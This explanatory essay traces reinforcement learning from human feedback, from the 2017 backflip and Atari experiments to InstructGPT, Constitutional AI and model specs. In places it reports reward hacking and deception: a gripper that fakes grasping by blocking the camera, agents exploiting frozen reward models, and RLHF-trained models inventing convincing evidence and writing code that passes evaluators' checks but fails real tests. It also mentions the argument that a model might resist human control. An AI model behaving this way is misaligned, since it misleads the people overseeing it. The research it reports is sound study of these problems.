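To fit the reward model, the system needs a rule that connects rewards to choices. Christiano and colleagues used the *Bradley–Terry model*, a 1952 method for turning paired comparisons into scores. If r̂(A) is the total reward that the reward model predicts over all the steps in clip A, the probability that a person prefers A to B is:

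P(A ≻ B) = exp(r̂(A)) / [exp(r̂(A)) + exp(r̂(B))]

Elo ratings in chess work in a similar way, with the difference between two players' ratings predicting how often one will beat the other.

Suppose each clip has only three steps. The reward model predicts rewards of 0.2, 0.8 and 1.0 for clip A and 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for clip B, for totals of 2 and 1. The predicted probability that the person will choose A is e² / (e² + e), or about 73 percent.

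Training reduces the *cross-entropy loss*, which measures how badly the predictions fit the answers:

loss = −Σ [μ(A) log P(A ≻ B) + μ(B) log P(B ≻ A)]

The sum runs over all the comparisons. If the person chose A, μ(A) is 1 and μ(B) is 0. For a tie, both are 0.5. The system discards pairs that the person could not compare. In the example, choosing A gives a loss of −log 0.73, or about 0.31, and choosing B gives about 1.31. If the person chose B, training would lower A's total and raise B's. The network needs many comparisons to learn which steps make a clip better, because each answer applies only to whole clips.

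People also sometimes press the wrong key, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that one answer in ten is random. This keeps every predicted probability between 5 and 95 percent. An answer that contradicts a ten-point difference in predicted reward then adds about 3 to the loss instead of about 10, so a single mistake has less influence on the reward model.

To choose useful questions, the system trains three reward models on different random samples of the answers, draws ten times as many candidate pairs as it needs, and shows the person the pairs on which the models disagree most. A pair with predicted probabilities of 10, 50 and 90 percent would come before one on which all three models predict 50 percent. Christiano and colleagues called this a crude approximation to choosing the most informative questions, and found that on some tasks it did worse than choosing at random.

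### Results on robots and Atari games

The researchers tested the system on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games. They hid each task's reward function from the agent and used it to measure the agent's performance. They also removed indirect clues, for example by covering the score on the Atari screen. Contractors gave most of the human feedback after reading a one- or two-sentence description of each task. In other runs, the feedback came from a *synthetic oracle*, a program that always prefers the clip with the higher true reward.

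| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robotics tasks | 700 per task | Nearly as good as training on the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 per game | Substantial learning in most games, but often below training on the true reward |
| Backflips by a one-legged robot | 900 | Repeated backflips with upright landings |
| Moving forward on one leg | 800 | Learned in under an hour of human time |
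| Driving level with other cars in the game Enduro | About 1,300 | Level for much of the episode, but confused by changes of background |

In the robotics tasks, human labels were between half as efficient as the oracle's and equally efficient. In most of the Atari games, human labels worked about as well as the same number of oracle labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40 percent fewer oracle labels. With human labels, the agent never got past the first level of Qbert, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. In DeepMind's announcement of the work, *Learning through human feedback*, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) wrote that the method failed completely in Qbert and Breakout. But in the paper, agents trained with oracle labels improved at Breakout, though they never matched agents trained on the true reward.

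The human results are weaker evidence than the synthetic ones because each comes from a single run, whereas the synthetic results average three or five. The researchers themselves gave the feedback for the last three behaviours in the table. Those behaviours had no existing reward function, so the researchers could judge them only by watching.

### Timing, clips and camera angles

Christiano and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time to see which mattered. When they collected all the labels at the start of training, the agent later reached situations the reward model had not been trained on. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to extremely long rallies. They concluded that people need to keep giving feedback while the agent learns.

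The human effort required also depends on what people are shown. On the robotics tasks, single frames would have required significantly more comparisons than clips to get the same results. Longer clips were more informative than shorter ones, but less informative per frame. People needed some time to understand even a very short clip, so the researchers chose the shortest length at which viewing time began to grow in proportion to clip length.

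People found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. To test the two formats without human inconsistency, the researchers had the oracle give each clip's exact total reward instead of comparing clips. Comparisons still worked much better in the robotics tasks, probably because rewards there vary widely in size, which makes exact totals hard to predict. In the Atari games, neither format was consistently better.

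OpenAI's 2017 announcement, *Learning from human preferences*, describes a failure that more labels might not have fixed. A robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead learned to hold its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only looked to the evaluators as if it was grasping it. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene so that evaluators could judge depth.

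### From saving trials to saving labels

Human feedback had acquired a new purpose, and researchers now wanted to economize on the feedback itself. In 2009, Knox and Stone had presented human training as a way to reduce "sample complexity", by which they meant the number of trials in the environment. In 2017, OpenAI wrote that its method showed promising "sample efficiency" because the backflip had needed fewer than 1,000 bits of human feedback (a choice between two clips conveys at most one bit).

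In the backflip experiment, the evaluator compared 900 pairs of 1.5-second clips, a total of 45 minutes of video, in less than an hour. The agent meanwhile accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience, so the evaluator saw about 1 percent of it.

The Atari agents trained for 50 million time steps. The 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips cover 275,000 of those steps, or 0.55 percent. Both results are closer to the paper's "less than 1%" than to the 0.1 percent in DeepMind's announcement.

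| | TAMER playing Tetris, 2009 | Preference system learning a backflip, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Experience in the environment | Three games to reach about 66 lines per game | About 70 simulated hours |
| Human input | About 10 minutes of practice and 15 minutes of training with two keys | About 900 comparisons in under an hour |
| Source of the goal | The experimenters told trainers to clear lines | The evaluator decided what looked like a backflip |
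| Use of the learned judgements | The agent takes the action with the highest predicted approval | The agent maximizes the total predicted reward over time |

The times for TAMER come from the instructions that Knox and Stone gave their trainers. The table shows that the later system used far more experience in the environment, and that this experience did not require a person's continuous attention. A TAMER trainer watches the agent as it acts, so 70 hours of real-time training would take 70 hours of the trainer's time. The two tasks are too different for the table to show which method is more efficient.

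Using more simulated experience to reduce the number of labels made sense because simulation was cheap. A simulated robot can practise much faster than real time, and falling over doesn't damage it. In the preprint of their paper, Christiano and colleagues estimated that an Atari run cost about $25 in computing and that 5,000 labels cost about $36 in labour, based on five hours at the US minimum wage. Watching all 50 million steps at normal speed would take about 926 hours and cost about $6,700 at the same wage.

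They concluded that further reductions in "sample-complexity", a term they now applied to human labels, were already bringing diminishing returns because computing cost about as much as the labels. The published version of the paper leaves out both the cost estimate and this conclusion.

The exchange is less attractive on a physical robot, which would wear down over 70 hours of practice and need resets and supervision throughout. The 2017 figures therefore support the preference method mainly for tasks that run in software.

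OpenAI's researchers also compared labeling with programming by spending two hours writing their own reward function for the backflip. It multiplied the robot's backward rotation by a factor that depended mostly on its height, with smaller terms for its movements. The robot trained with this function flipped, but less elegantly than the one trained on comparisons.

### The return of the better-shaped reward

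The speed-up justification reappeared in the results. On the robotics tasks, agents trained with 1,400 labels did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggested that the learned reward might be better *shaped*, because the reward model gives positive rewards to behaviour that usually comes before success. A corridor robot with such a reward model might get a reward for approaching its charger as well as for reaching it.

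However, those 1,400 labels came from the synthetic oracle, so they contained no human insight into how to learn the task. If better shaping was the cause, it came from how the reward model generalized. In the published version, Christiano and colleagues added that the difference might instead come from the scale of the rewards or a bonus for varied behaviour.

Two other results do involve people, who in both cases specified a goal and also made it easier to reach. In a robotics task with a four-legged robot called Ant, the instructions asked contractors to prefer clips in which it stood upright. Training on their labels clearly outperformed training on the oracle's, even though the true reward also included a bonus for staying upright. In the game Enduro, random exploration rarely leads to overtaking another car, so an ordinary agent has little to learn from. Contractors rewarded any progress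 toward overtaking, and the agent trained on their labels beat one trained on the game's score with the same learning algorithm.

A follow-up study suggests that such help is unreliable. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) compared human and synthetic labels in nine games. Human labels did better than synthetic ones only in Beamrider. They did about as well in most games and clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, which requires long exploration.

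The annotator in Montezuma's Revenge penalized deaths, which do not reduce the game's score, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, the annotators prioritized hitting the ball. The agent could then gain reward by dropping the ball, because the restart gave it an easy hit. The shaping theorem predicts this kind of problem, since the extra reward for a hit had no matching penalty for dropping the ball. Ibarz and colleagues also found that annotators liked clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. This produced "reward pits", in which the agent repeated fruitless behaviour.

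### Demonstrations as a way to save labels

Christiano had already described the shortage of labels in a 2016 note on *semi-supervised reinforcement learning*. The agent's reward depends on everything it does, but it sees that reward for only a small fraction of its behaviour and has to use the unlabelled rest to learn faster. In one version, the agent can ask to see the reward for particular episodes, and the aim is to reduce both the number of requests and the total training time. One proposed solution was to learn a reward model from the labelled fraction.

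Ibarz and colleagues objected that comparisons are an inefficient way to get information from people, since they provide only a few hundred bits per hour. Their largest experiments used 6,800 labels per game, which takes about nine hours at their rate of 750 an hour. To reduce the labeling needed, they first trained the agent to imitate an expert's recorded games and then used comparisons to improve it.

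Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. Without them, agents made no progress on Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye, because they never reached situations that gave an annotator anything useful to compare. The recordings for Montezuma's Revenge contain about 20 minutes of play. Like Lin's lessons in 1992, the demonstrations helped agents explore, but they reduced the number of labels needed as well as the number of trials.

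The recordings could also supply labels directly. At the start of training, the system paired clips of the agent with clips of the expert and automatically marked the expert's as better. In Private Eye, the agent did much worse with comparisons alone than with simple imitation, and the automatic labels helped narrow the gap. They lowered performance in Breakout, where the expert never used the best strategy, tunneling through the wall of bricks.

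Several more obvious ways to save labels did not work. Choosing questions by how much the reward models disagreed was no better than choosing at random, and it slowed training. A standard technique for learning from unlabelled data made little difference and caused instability.

Reusing a finished reward model would also save labels, so Ibarz and colleagues froze successful models and trained new agents on them. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents found loopholes in the models, and their predicted reward rose while their true score collapsed. When annotators kept labelling during training, they could mark such behaviour as bad once it became common.

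### From 900 comparisons to 50

Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) found in *PEBBLE* that wasting environment samples can also waste labels, because an agent that learns slowly from its experience needs supervision for longer. The 2017 system used algorithms that discard experience after learning from it, partly because its reward model kept changing and stored rewards would go out of date. For example, a clumsy half-turn might be stored with a reward of 0.8 when the latest reward model would give it 0.2.

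PEBBLE keeps all the agent's experience and recalculates every stored reward whenever the reward model changes. It also lets the agent explore before anyone gives feedback. During this phase the agent earns a reward for reaching states that are unlike those it has already visited:

r = log ‖s − sₖ‖

Here sₖ is the *k*-th closest state to s among those in the agent's memory. The reward is larger when s is farther from familiar states. An agent that has explored can give a teacher more varied clips to compare than a new agent that only twitches on the floor.

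With 1,400 synthetic labels, PEBBLE matched an agent trained on the true reward in three walking and running tasks. A version of the 2017 method given 2,100 labels did not match its own counterpart trained on the true reward. Human trainers using PEBBLE taught a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip with 50 comparisons of one-second clips, or 100 seconds of video. The 2017 system needed 900 comparisons for the same task. The researchers were the trainers in both cases, so the eighteenfold reduction may not hold for ordinary users.

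PEBBLE also shows labels improving on a coded goal. An agent trained on a standard reward function for walking got the maximum score while using only one leg. Lee and colleagues used 200 human comparisons to teach it to walk on both.

By this time, saving labels had become part of the definition of the problem. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a set of standard tests, defined the goal of preference-based reinforcement learning as training an agent to behave as a teacher wants with as few queries as possible. Real people were too slow for repeated tests, so *B-Pref* replaced them with simulated teachers, including some that make mistakes or pay most attention to the end of a clip. One gives the wrong answer 10 percent of the time, which is at the upper end of the 5 to 10 percent error rate that Ibarz and colleagues had observed in people.

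Methods that learned efficiently from a perfect simulated teacher often did poorly when the teacher could be wrong, so a low label count with a perfect teacher may underestimate how many labels real people would have to give. Choosing questions by uncertainty helped on a difficult four-legged walking task, but the benefits of such design choices varied between tasks.

### Reducing labels in 2025 and 2026

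Researchers have continued to work on how many questions to ask people and which ones to choose. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists annotators' workload among the field's open problems, and *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) combines reward models with methods from preference-based optimization that need fewer labels. *SENIOR* (2025) selects pairs of clips with clearly different motion, because people can compare them easily and label them more reliably. This addresses a weakness of selecting the pairs a reward model is least certain about, which may also be hard for people to compare.

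Another approach is to spread the work among non-experts. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines feedback from several trainers, accounts for differences in their reliability, and requests feedback on the actions the agent is least certain about. The method learned faster from the same amount of feedback, but the trainers were simulated.

Other methods need fewer labels because they start with more information. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) adds a reward learned from people's comparisons to an approximate reward available in advance. In one test, five volunteers made 400 comparisons in total to teach a simulated robot to open a window. The method learned faster and succeeded more often than PEBBLE, which performed poorly with so few labels. However, the volunteers could see a reward total above each clip, which may have influenced their choices.

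*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) presents a method that reduces labelling in *offline* learning, where the agent learns from recorded behaviour and cannot practise. The method first learns a general description of the environment without rewards, then uses people's preferences to identify the goal. The researchers warn that using less human feedback does not remove the need for careful oversight.

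A count of labels can leave out the demonstrations, recorded data or earlier training that a method also needed. *UBP2* (2026) therefore starts without prior experience data or pretrained models, and learns a reward only from new interactions and human preferences. It describes using human feedback efficiently as an unsolved problem, and notes that collecting experience can also be impractical where mistakes are dangerous. In those settings, researchers have to limit both labels and trials.

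## From specifying tasks to specifying values

The people whose feedback taught a simulated robot to do backflips in 2017 only needed to know what a backflip looks like. Between 2018 and 2022, researchers extended the same method to programs that respond to almost any written request. Judging such a program is harder because the judge has to decide whether the program should do what the user said, what the user meant, or something else.

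### Instructions, intentions, preferences and values

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguished six things that designers could align an AI system with. A single request can show how they differ. Suppose a user tells an AI assistant, "Get me £500 from my sister by tonight." The sister's bank password is stored on the user's computer, but the user intends to borrow the money by inventing a medical bill. The user has always spent such loans on betting, because they mistakenly believe in a system for picking winners. Without that belief, they would rather have a holiday. They are also behind with the rent and could face eviction.

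| Goal of alignment | What the assistant should do | Result in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Literally what the user says | It transfers £500 from the sister's account |
| Expressed intentions | What the user means | It writes to the sister about a medical bill |
| Revealed preferences | What the user's behaviour shows they prefer | It gets the loan and bets the money |
| Informed preferences | What the user would want if rational and informed | It gets the loan and books a holiday |
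| Interests | What is objectively best for the user | It gets the loan and pays the rent |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as an individual or society defines this | It refuses to invent a bill and offers to help the user ask honestly |

Each of the first five goals leads the assistant to rob or deceive the sister. Gabriel explains that better information does not solve this, because a person can be rational and well informed and still want to harm someone. Serving the user's interests does not solve it either, since stealing may benefit a person without being permissible. The sister is easy to overlook because, as *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) points out, alignment research has tended to concentrate on a single human operator.

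Aligning the assistant with values protects the sister, but somebody has to choose the values. Some families might accept a small lie to avoid eviction. Gabriel concluded that the main task is to find a fair way for people who reasonably disagree to choose principles, and that this doesn't require identifying the true moral theory first. A principle can also combine several of the goals, such as following the user's intentions unless this would harm someone else.

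### Reward modelling as an alignment programme

Two years earlier, in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) had defined the "agent alignment problem" as creating agents that behave as their users intend. They proposed to solve it with the method from the 2017 experiments. A reward model would learn *what* to achieve from the user's feedback, and an agent would learn *how* to achieve it by reinforcement learning.

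In reward modelling, the user judges outcomes and the agent works out which actions lead to them, whereas TAMER's trainers had to judge the long-term effects of each move. A user who knows a good method can still give hints by teaching a shaped reward, but the approach does not depend on them.

The plan assumes that a program can learn people's intentions accurately enough and that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. In support of the first assumption, Leike and colleagues argued that most people learn what others want, and that machine learning can already handle fuzzy concepts such as the visual difference between cats and dogs.

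Leike and colleagues left open whose preferences an agent should follow and how to combine different people's preferences. They described their approach as "agnostic to the ethical paradigm", provided that people supply enough feedback. They also gave a short argument that a suitable reward function exists whenever acceptable behaviour is possible. Such a function could reward the agent every few steps only if its history of actions and observations so far belongs to the set of acceptable histories. The best policy for this reward will always produce acceptable behaviour, whatever moral theory defined the set.

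Gabriel doubted that engineers could solve the technical problem first and load any set of values later. A reinforcement learning agent maximizes a total, much as a utilitarian does, whereas rights are supposed to be hard to trade for other benefits. Suppose a reward model gives 1 point for each person helped and −10 for a lie. An agent that can help 12 people by telling one lie gains 2 points. The reward function in Leike and colleagues' argument avoids this because one forbidden lie ends all future reward. But people would have to teach that function through feedback, and the 2017 reward model added up a score for each step, which naturally lets good steps offset bad ones. Leike and colleagues acknowledged that a reward model might be unable to represent or learn the right function in practice. Their claim to neutrality is therefore stronger for reward functions in general than for the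 ones people can teach.

Learning from people also requires a moral choice about which people to learn from, and engineers make that choice even when they accept feedback from whoever happens to supply it. Gabriel asks, for instance, whether the data should include the behaviour of people who are plainly unethical.

### Cheerful sentences and short summaries

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied reward modelling to a *language model*, a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text. They wrote that people often express complex information about values in language, but the tasks they used were modest. Workers hired through Scale AI read an excerpt from a book and picked the best of four short continuations. One task asked for the most "positive and happy" continuation, and told workers to treat sexually explicit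 or offensive text as strongly negative. Another asked for the most vivid physical description. The researchers trained on 5,000 choices per task, after which people preferred the new model's continuations to the original's 88 percent of the time for mood and 86 percent for description.

In reinforcement learning terms, the language model is the policy, the text so far is the state, and each action adds another piece of text. The reward model scores the finished response. Ziegler and colleagues subtracted a penalty from this score to keep the new model close to the original:

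R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / ρ(y | x)]

Here x is the prompt, y the response and r the reward model's score. The new model gives the response a probability of π(y | x), the original model gives it ρ(y | x), and β sets the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.05 and the new model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a response, the penalty is 0.05 × log 1,000, or about 0.35. This lowers a score of 2 to about 1.65.

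The penalty was also part of the goal. The workers judged only the style, so even in this small task their feedback specified only some of what the researchers wanted. Ziegler and colleagues relied on the original model to keep the text coherent and on topic. When they trained a model on an automatic measure of positive mood with no penalty, it wrote cheerful but incoherent text.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) defined its task as writing the best possible short summaries "according to our judgments". The researchers could not compare enough summaries themselves, so they hired labelers to compare summaries of Reddit posts. The instructions listed six qualities, with the most important first: capturing the essence of the post, clarity, accuracy, serving the same purpose as the post, brevity and matching its style. The researchers trained the labelers,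 answered their questions in a chat room and dismissed the weakest.

A model trained on 64,832 human comparisons wrote summaries that people preferred to the original posters' own 61 percent of the time. For a model ten times as large trained to imitate the posters' summaries, the figure was 43 percent. Length accounted for some of the advantage, and controlling for it lowered the feedback models' scores by about 5 percentage points. The feedback was still a way to specify a task, because the researchers had decided what made a good summary and the labelers judged on their behalf.

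### Helpful, honest and harmless

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) at the AI company Anthropic set a much broader goal in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. They wanted a general assistant aligned with human values, meaning one that was helpful, honest and harmless. They acknowledged that these words are ambiguous and that ideas of harm vary between cultures. They also left open whether a system should be aligned with people's preferences, their idealized preferences, their wellbeing or an ethical ranking of outcomes.

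Their feedback came from U.S. workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Given only simple instructions, the workers could ask the assistant for help with any text-based task, and they picked the more helpful and honest of two responses. They made about 6,000 comparisons, which the researchers used to test models, not to train them. The assistant's manner came mainly from a 4,600-word prompt containing 14 sample conversations.

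Askell and colleagues also tried to improve "sample efficiency", which here meant learning more from each human comparison. They first trained their *preference models*, another name for reward models, on public data that already contained people's judgements, such as the popularity of answers on Stack Exchange. The models then needed fewer new comparisons.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models. It described the goal as following the user's intentions, but counted staying truthful and avoiding bias and harm as implicit intentions. These would often be values on Gabriel's list, since a user who invents a medical bill does not intend the assistant to be truthful.

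Ouyang and colleagues hired 40 contractors on the basis of a screening test and worked in three steps:

1. The contractors wrote good responses to about 13,000 prompts, some from OpenAI's customers and others that contractors had written themselves. The model learned to imitate these responses.
2. The contractors ranked several of the model's responses to the same prompt by which they preferred. A reward model learned to predict these rankings, using about 33,000 prompts.
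3. The model practised on about 31,000 further prompts and adjusted itself to increase the reward model's score, without new human labels.

People preferred the largest InstructGPT model's responses 85 percent of the time over those of GPT-3, which was the same size but lacked this training. They even preferred responses from an InstructGPT model with less than a hundredth as many parameters (adjustable numbers) as GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the procedure aligned the models with the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labelers and themselves, and did not conclude that they had captured human values.

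Anthropic's next project also trained models to avoid harm, which InstructGPT's training had not included. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) gave crowdworkers two jobs. In one, workers asked for help and picked the more helpful and honest of two responses. In the other, they tried to provoke bad behaviour, for example by asking for help with a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful response. Bai and colleagues mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant's responses to those of professional writers about 57 percent of the time, but Bai and colleagues cautioned that this might not reflect performance on real tasks.

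The researchers' language shifted unevenly from tasks to values. Ziegler and colleagues mentioned values while teaching a model to write cheerful sentences, and Ouyang and colleagues disclaimed them while training a general assistant. But the range of requests grew from paper to paper, and judges had to apply more unstated standards. A crowdworker who compares two replies about a bank robbery has to consider whether anyone should have written them, which a labeler who compares two summaries can usually ignore.

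### The case for learning values from comparisons

The argument for specifying values through human feedback has four premises:

1. Nobody can write the goal down.
2. People recognise good behaviour when they see it.
3. Their comparisons reveal what they value.
4. A program can safely optimise a model of those comparisons.

The summarisation work provides good evidence for the first premise. Researchers had long scored summaries with ROUGE, a formula that measures how much of a summary's wording also appears in a human-written one. Stiennon and colleagues found that ROUGE matched their labelers' preferences about 57 percent of the time when both summaries came from the imitating models. When both came from a model trained on feedback, the figure fell to about 50 percent, no better than chance, while the learned reward model still matched people's preferences 62 percent of the time.

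But the researchers had also written instructions for their labelers, so they could describe the goal in English, though not in a formula. They would reply that the description was incomplete. Stiennon and colleagues told labelers that there were no firm rules for trading off the six qualities, and that they would learn how to do it through practice. Ziegler and colleagues gave their labelers about 50 worked examples for each style task because the instructions did not fully define it. The first premise is therefore true of formulas but only partly true of English. This difference mattered little while only people could follow instructions in English.

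### Whether people recognise good behaviour

Leike and colleagues supported the second premise with an analogy from computer science. Finding a route that visits every point on a network exactly once and returns to the start can take a very long time, but checking a proposed route is quick. Likewise, many people can recognise a good novel without being able to write one.

Labelers preferred summaries from Ziegler and colleagues' models to human-written ones for 96 percent of Reddit posts and 84 percent of news articles. But the models mostly copied whole sentences, doing so 71 percent of the time for Reddit and 98 percent for news. Copying kept the summaries accurate, and labelers could work quickly by looking for copied text. The researchers had wanted a different kind of quality but had not told labelers to penalize copying.

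Better training for labelers helped. In Stiennon and colleagues' test on their own summaries, labelers agreed with researchers 77 percent of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with one another. Such training works when the researchers know what they want and are entitled to decide it. Stiennon and colleagues warned against treating researchers' labels as the "gold standard" where people disagree about good behaviour, and recommended including members of the groups a system would affect.

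Some outcomes are too long or technical for anyone to judge unaided. For these, Leike and colleagues proposed *recursive reward modelling*, in which people train simpler agents to help them judge more capable ones. To judge an agent that writes fantasy novels, for example, a person could use other agents, also trained by reward modelling, to summarise the plot, check the grammar and follow the characters' development. Leike and colleagues did not know whether the helpers' mistakes would shrink or accumulate from one stage to the next.

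### Whether comparisons reveal values

Gabriel gave three reasons to doubt that preferences are a good guide to values. People want things that harm them, as the betting user does. They also have preferences, some malicious, about how others should live. And people who have had few opportunities may learn to want less than they deserve. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) applies this doubt to recommendations based on clicks, since a person may click on a link without benefiting from it.

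These objections apply less directly to paid labelers. A labeler who picks the more helpful of two answers is applying a standard to someone else's request, so the labeler's own bad habits need not affect the choice. But the choice shows how the labeler applies that standard and little about what the labeler values overall. Bai and colleagues found that preference models trained mainly on helpfulness did much worse than chance at judging harmlessness, and that models trained mainly on harmlessness did much worse than chance at judging helpfulness. Training on both kinds of comparison largely fixed this, but only because the researchers had thought to ask labelers about both.

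*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) explains the gap more generally. It argues that people construct their preferences from their values, norms and reasons, so a preference is evidence about those things and can stand in for them, but should not be the target. The paper also distinguishes judging something good of its kind from judging it best all things considered. A labeler might pick the letter with the invented medical bill when asked which of two letters to the sister is more persuasive, but pick the honest one when asked which the user should send.

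Even the second question leaves out the labeler's reason. One person may prefer the honest letter because honesty matters, and another because the sister would discover the lie. They give the same label but would disagree about a lie that nobody could discover. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) criticises Gabriel's definition of values as too vague to use, and proposes defining values as criteria for choosing that are not merely a means to something else. By that definition, only the first person's choice expresses the value of honesty. A researcher would have to ask both people for their reasons as well as their choices to tell them apart.

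### Whether the learned model is safe to optimise

Leike and colleagues thought the method's greatest weakness might be that agents can exploit errors in the reward model. Stiennon and colleagues found that pushing a model too far toward a high predicted score made its summaries worse. One usual remedy is to penalize drift from the original model, as Ziegler and colleagues did. Another is to keep collecting feedback, as Bai and colleagues did when they updated their models about once a week with new comparisons.

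An accurate reward model is not enough if the software around it fails. Ziegler and colleagues once introduced a bug that reversed the signs of both the reward and the penalty. The workers' instructions treated sexually explicit text as very bad, so the model learned to write only that, in natural language, whatever the prompt. The labels had conveyed the workers' standard well enough for the model to learn its opposite. The researchers were asleep and did not notice until training had finished.

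*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) later dropped the separate reward model and adjusted a language model directly to fit people's comparisons, without reinforcement learning. In the paper's experiments, this method matched or improved on standard RLHF at summarising and answering single questions, and was much simpler to run. Fewer components can go wrong, but the model still learns from the same comparisons, including any errors in them. The method also separates the two reasons for involving people, because human judgements still supply the goal but there is no longer any trial and error for them to speed up.

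### Written principles

Once language models could follow instructions in English, researchers could give a model something like the guidelines they had written for labelers. *Constitutional AI* (2022), from Anthropic, describes an attempt to train a helpful and harmless assistant using human labels only for helpfulness. For harmlessness, the model itself judged responses using a list of written principles called a constitution. For comparison, the researchers also trained models on human labels for both qualities.

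A principle against helping users deceive other people would cover the letter to the sister even if no labeler had seen a similar request. People could also read the principle, whereas they would have to test a reward model case by case to find out what it had learned. This weakens the first premise, since developers can write down part of the goal. However, how the model applies the principle depends on its use of words like "deception", which it learned from text that people wrote. *Constitutional AI* also started from a model that had learned to be helpful from human feedback, so the written principles added to earlier human judgements without replacing all of them.

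By 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI had published long documents of this kind. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour Anthropic intends for its model Claude, and states that the document plays a crucial role in training. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses it to generate training data and to rank responses, which crowdworkers did in Bai and colleagues' project. The constitution absolutely prohibits a few things, such as helping with biological weapons, but relies mainly on principles. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that models need to understand the reasons for good behaviour in order to use judgement in new situations.

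OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. According to *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI trains its models to follow this document and evaluates them against it, but they do not yet follow it perfectly. The Model Spec includes a "chain of command", in which a model gives priority first to OpenAI's rules, then to the developer who built the application, and then to the user. OpenAI says developers and users can override most of the guidelines. On Gabriel's list, this arrangement is closer to following instructions and intentions within limits, and Anthropic's is closer to values.

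People disagree about whether it is safer to train a model to follow instructions or to hold values. In the comments on *Claude's new constitution*, a LessWrong post, one participant reports a common argument for obedience. A model with long-term goals of its own might conclude that it should resist human control for the greater good, whereas a model that only follows its current instructions has less reason to. The discussion also includes a complaint that Anthropic is too optimistic about teaching a model values. The case for values is that nobody can write an instruction for every situation, and an obedient assistant would lie to the sister unless a rule forbade it. Which approach is safer depends on whether a developer can check that a model has learned the intended values before relying on them.

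These documents also change the purpose of human feedback. In the 2022 projects, comparisons of responses largely defined good behaviour. Fortune describes Anthropic's method as using written principles to critique and revise responses, "rather than relying solely on human feedback". OpenAI's *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) calls the Model Spec a "living document" that changes as the company gathers community feedback and finds cases the document does not cover. People can therefore help specify the goal by criticising the rules as well as comparing responses.

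## Inherited assumptions about the people who give feedback

Developers who learn from people's feedback have to assume something about those people, such as that they can tell good behaviour from bad, whether the feedback compares two replies or criticises a published list of rules. Many of these assumptions are older than chatbots. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) argues that RLHF inherited assumptions from earlier technologies and that some of them have become blind spots.

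Their main example is control theory, the mathematics of steering physical systems. An engineer can design a controller to use as little energy as possible and then check whether it does. RLHF applies similar optimization methods to language, where there is often no such check. Lambert and colleagues divide the inherited premises into *assumptions*, which are explicit in some theoretical literature, and *presumptions*, which researchers follow in practice but seldom state. One assumption they list is that preferences can be measured. The presumptions they list include that a single model can represent many users by pooling their judgements, and that shifts in people's preferences over time do no serious harm.

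The argument also applies to the research on human trainers, which often assumed that the person knows the right answer, that mistakes are random, that one person can stand in for another, and that the agent does not change the person. These assumptions were fairly safe while a coded reward defined success. There is good evidence that RLHF inherited them, but less evidence that researchers failed to notice.

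### The person knows the right answer

Whitehead's critic knew the best move in every state because Whitehead defined it that way. A real critic would make mistakes, but the robot would also receive a reward from its environment, which could correct for bad advice given enough experience. A chatbot trained only on people's ratings has no other reward to correct their mistakes. If a wrong answer convinces the raters, the chatbot learns to give more answers like it.

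*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether this happens. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a difficult problem. The researchers trained models on rewards that imitated human judgements, and hired 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge the models' work from before and after this training. The readers had three minutes per answer, and the students ten minutes per program. The researchers then compared these judgements with the correct ones.

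| Task and source of the reward | Judgements that were wrong, before → after | Wrong answers that people approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading: people's judgements of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading: votes from the website Chatbot Arena | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming: two simple tests of the program | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the models' work after training, although the work was hardly more accurate. In the first row, they were wrong more than half the time. The programmers spent slightly longer on each program than before, so the evaluators had not become lazier. But the trained models argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. They also wrote programs that were harder to read and passed every test the evaluators thought of, even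 when the programs failed most of the official tests.

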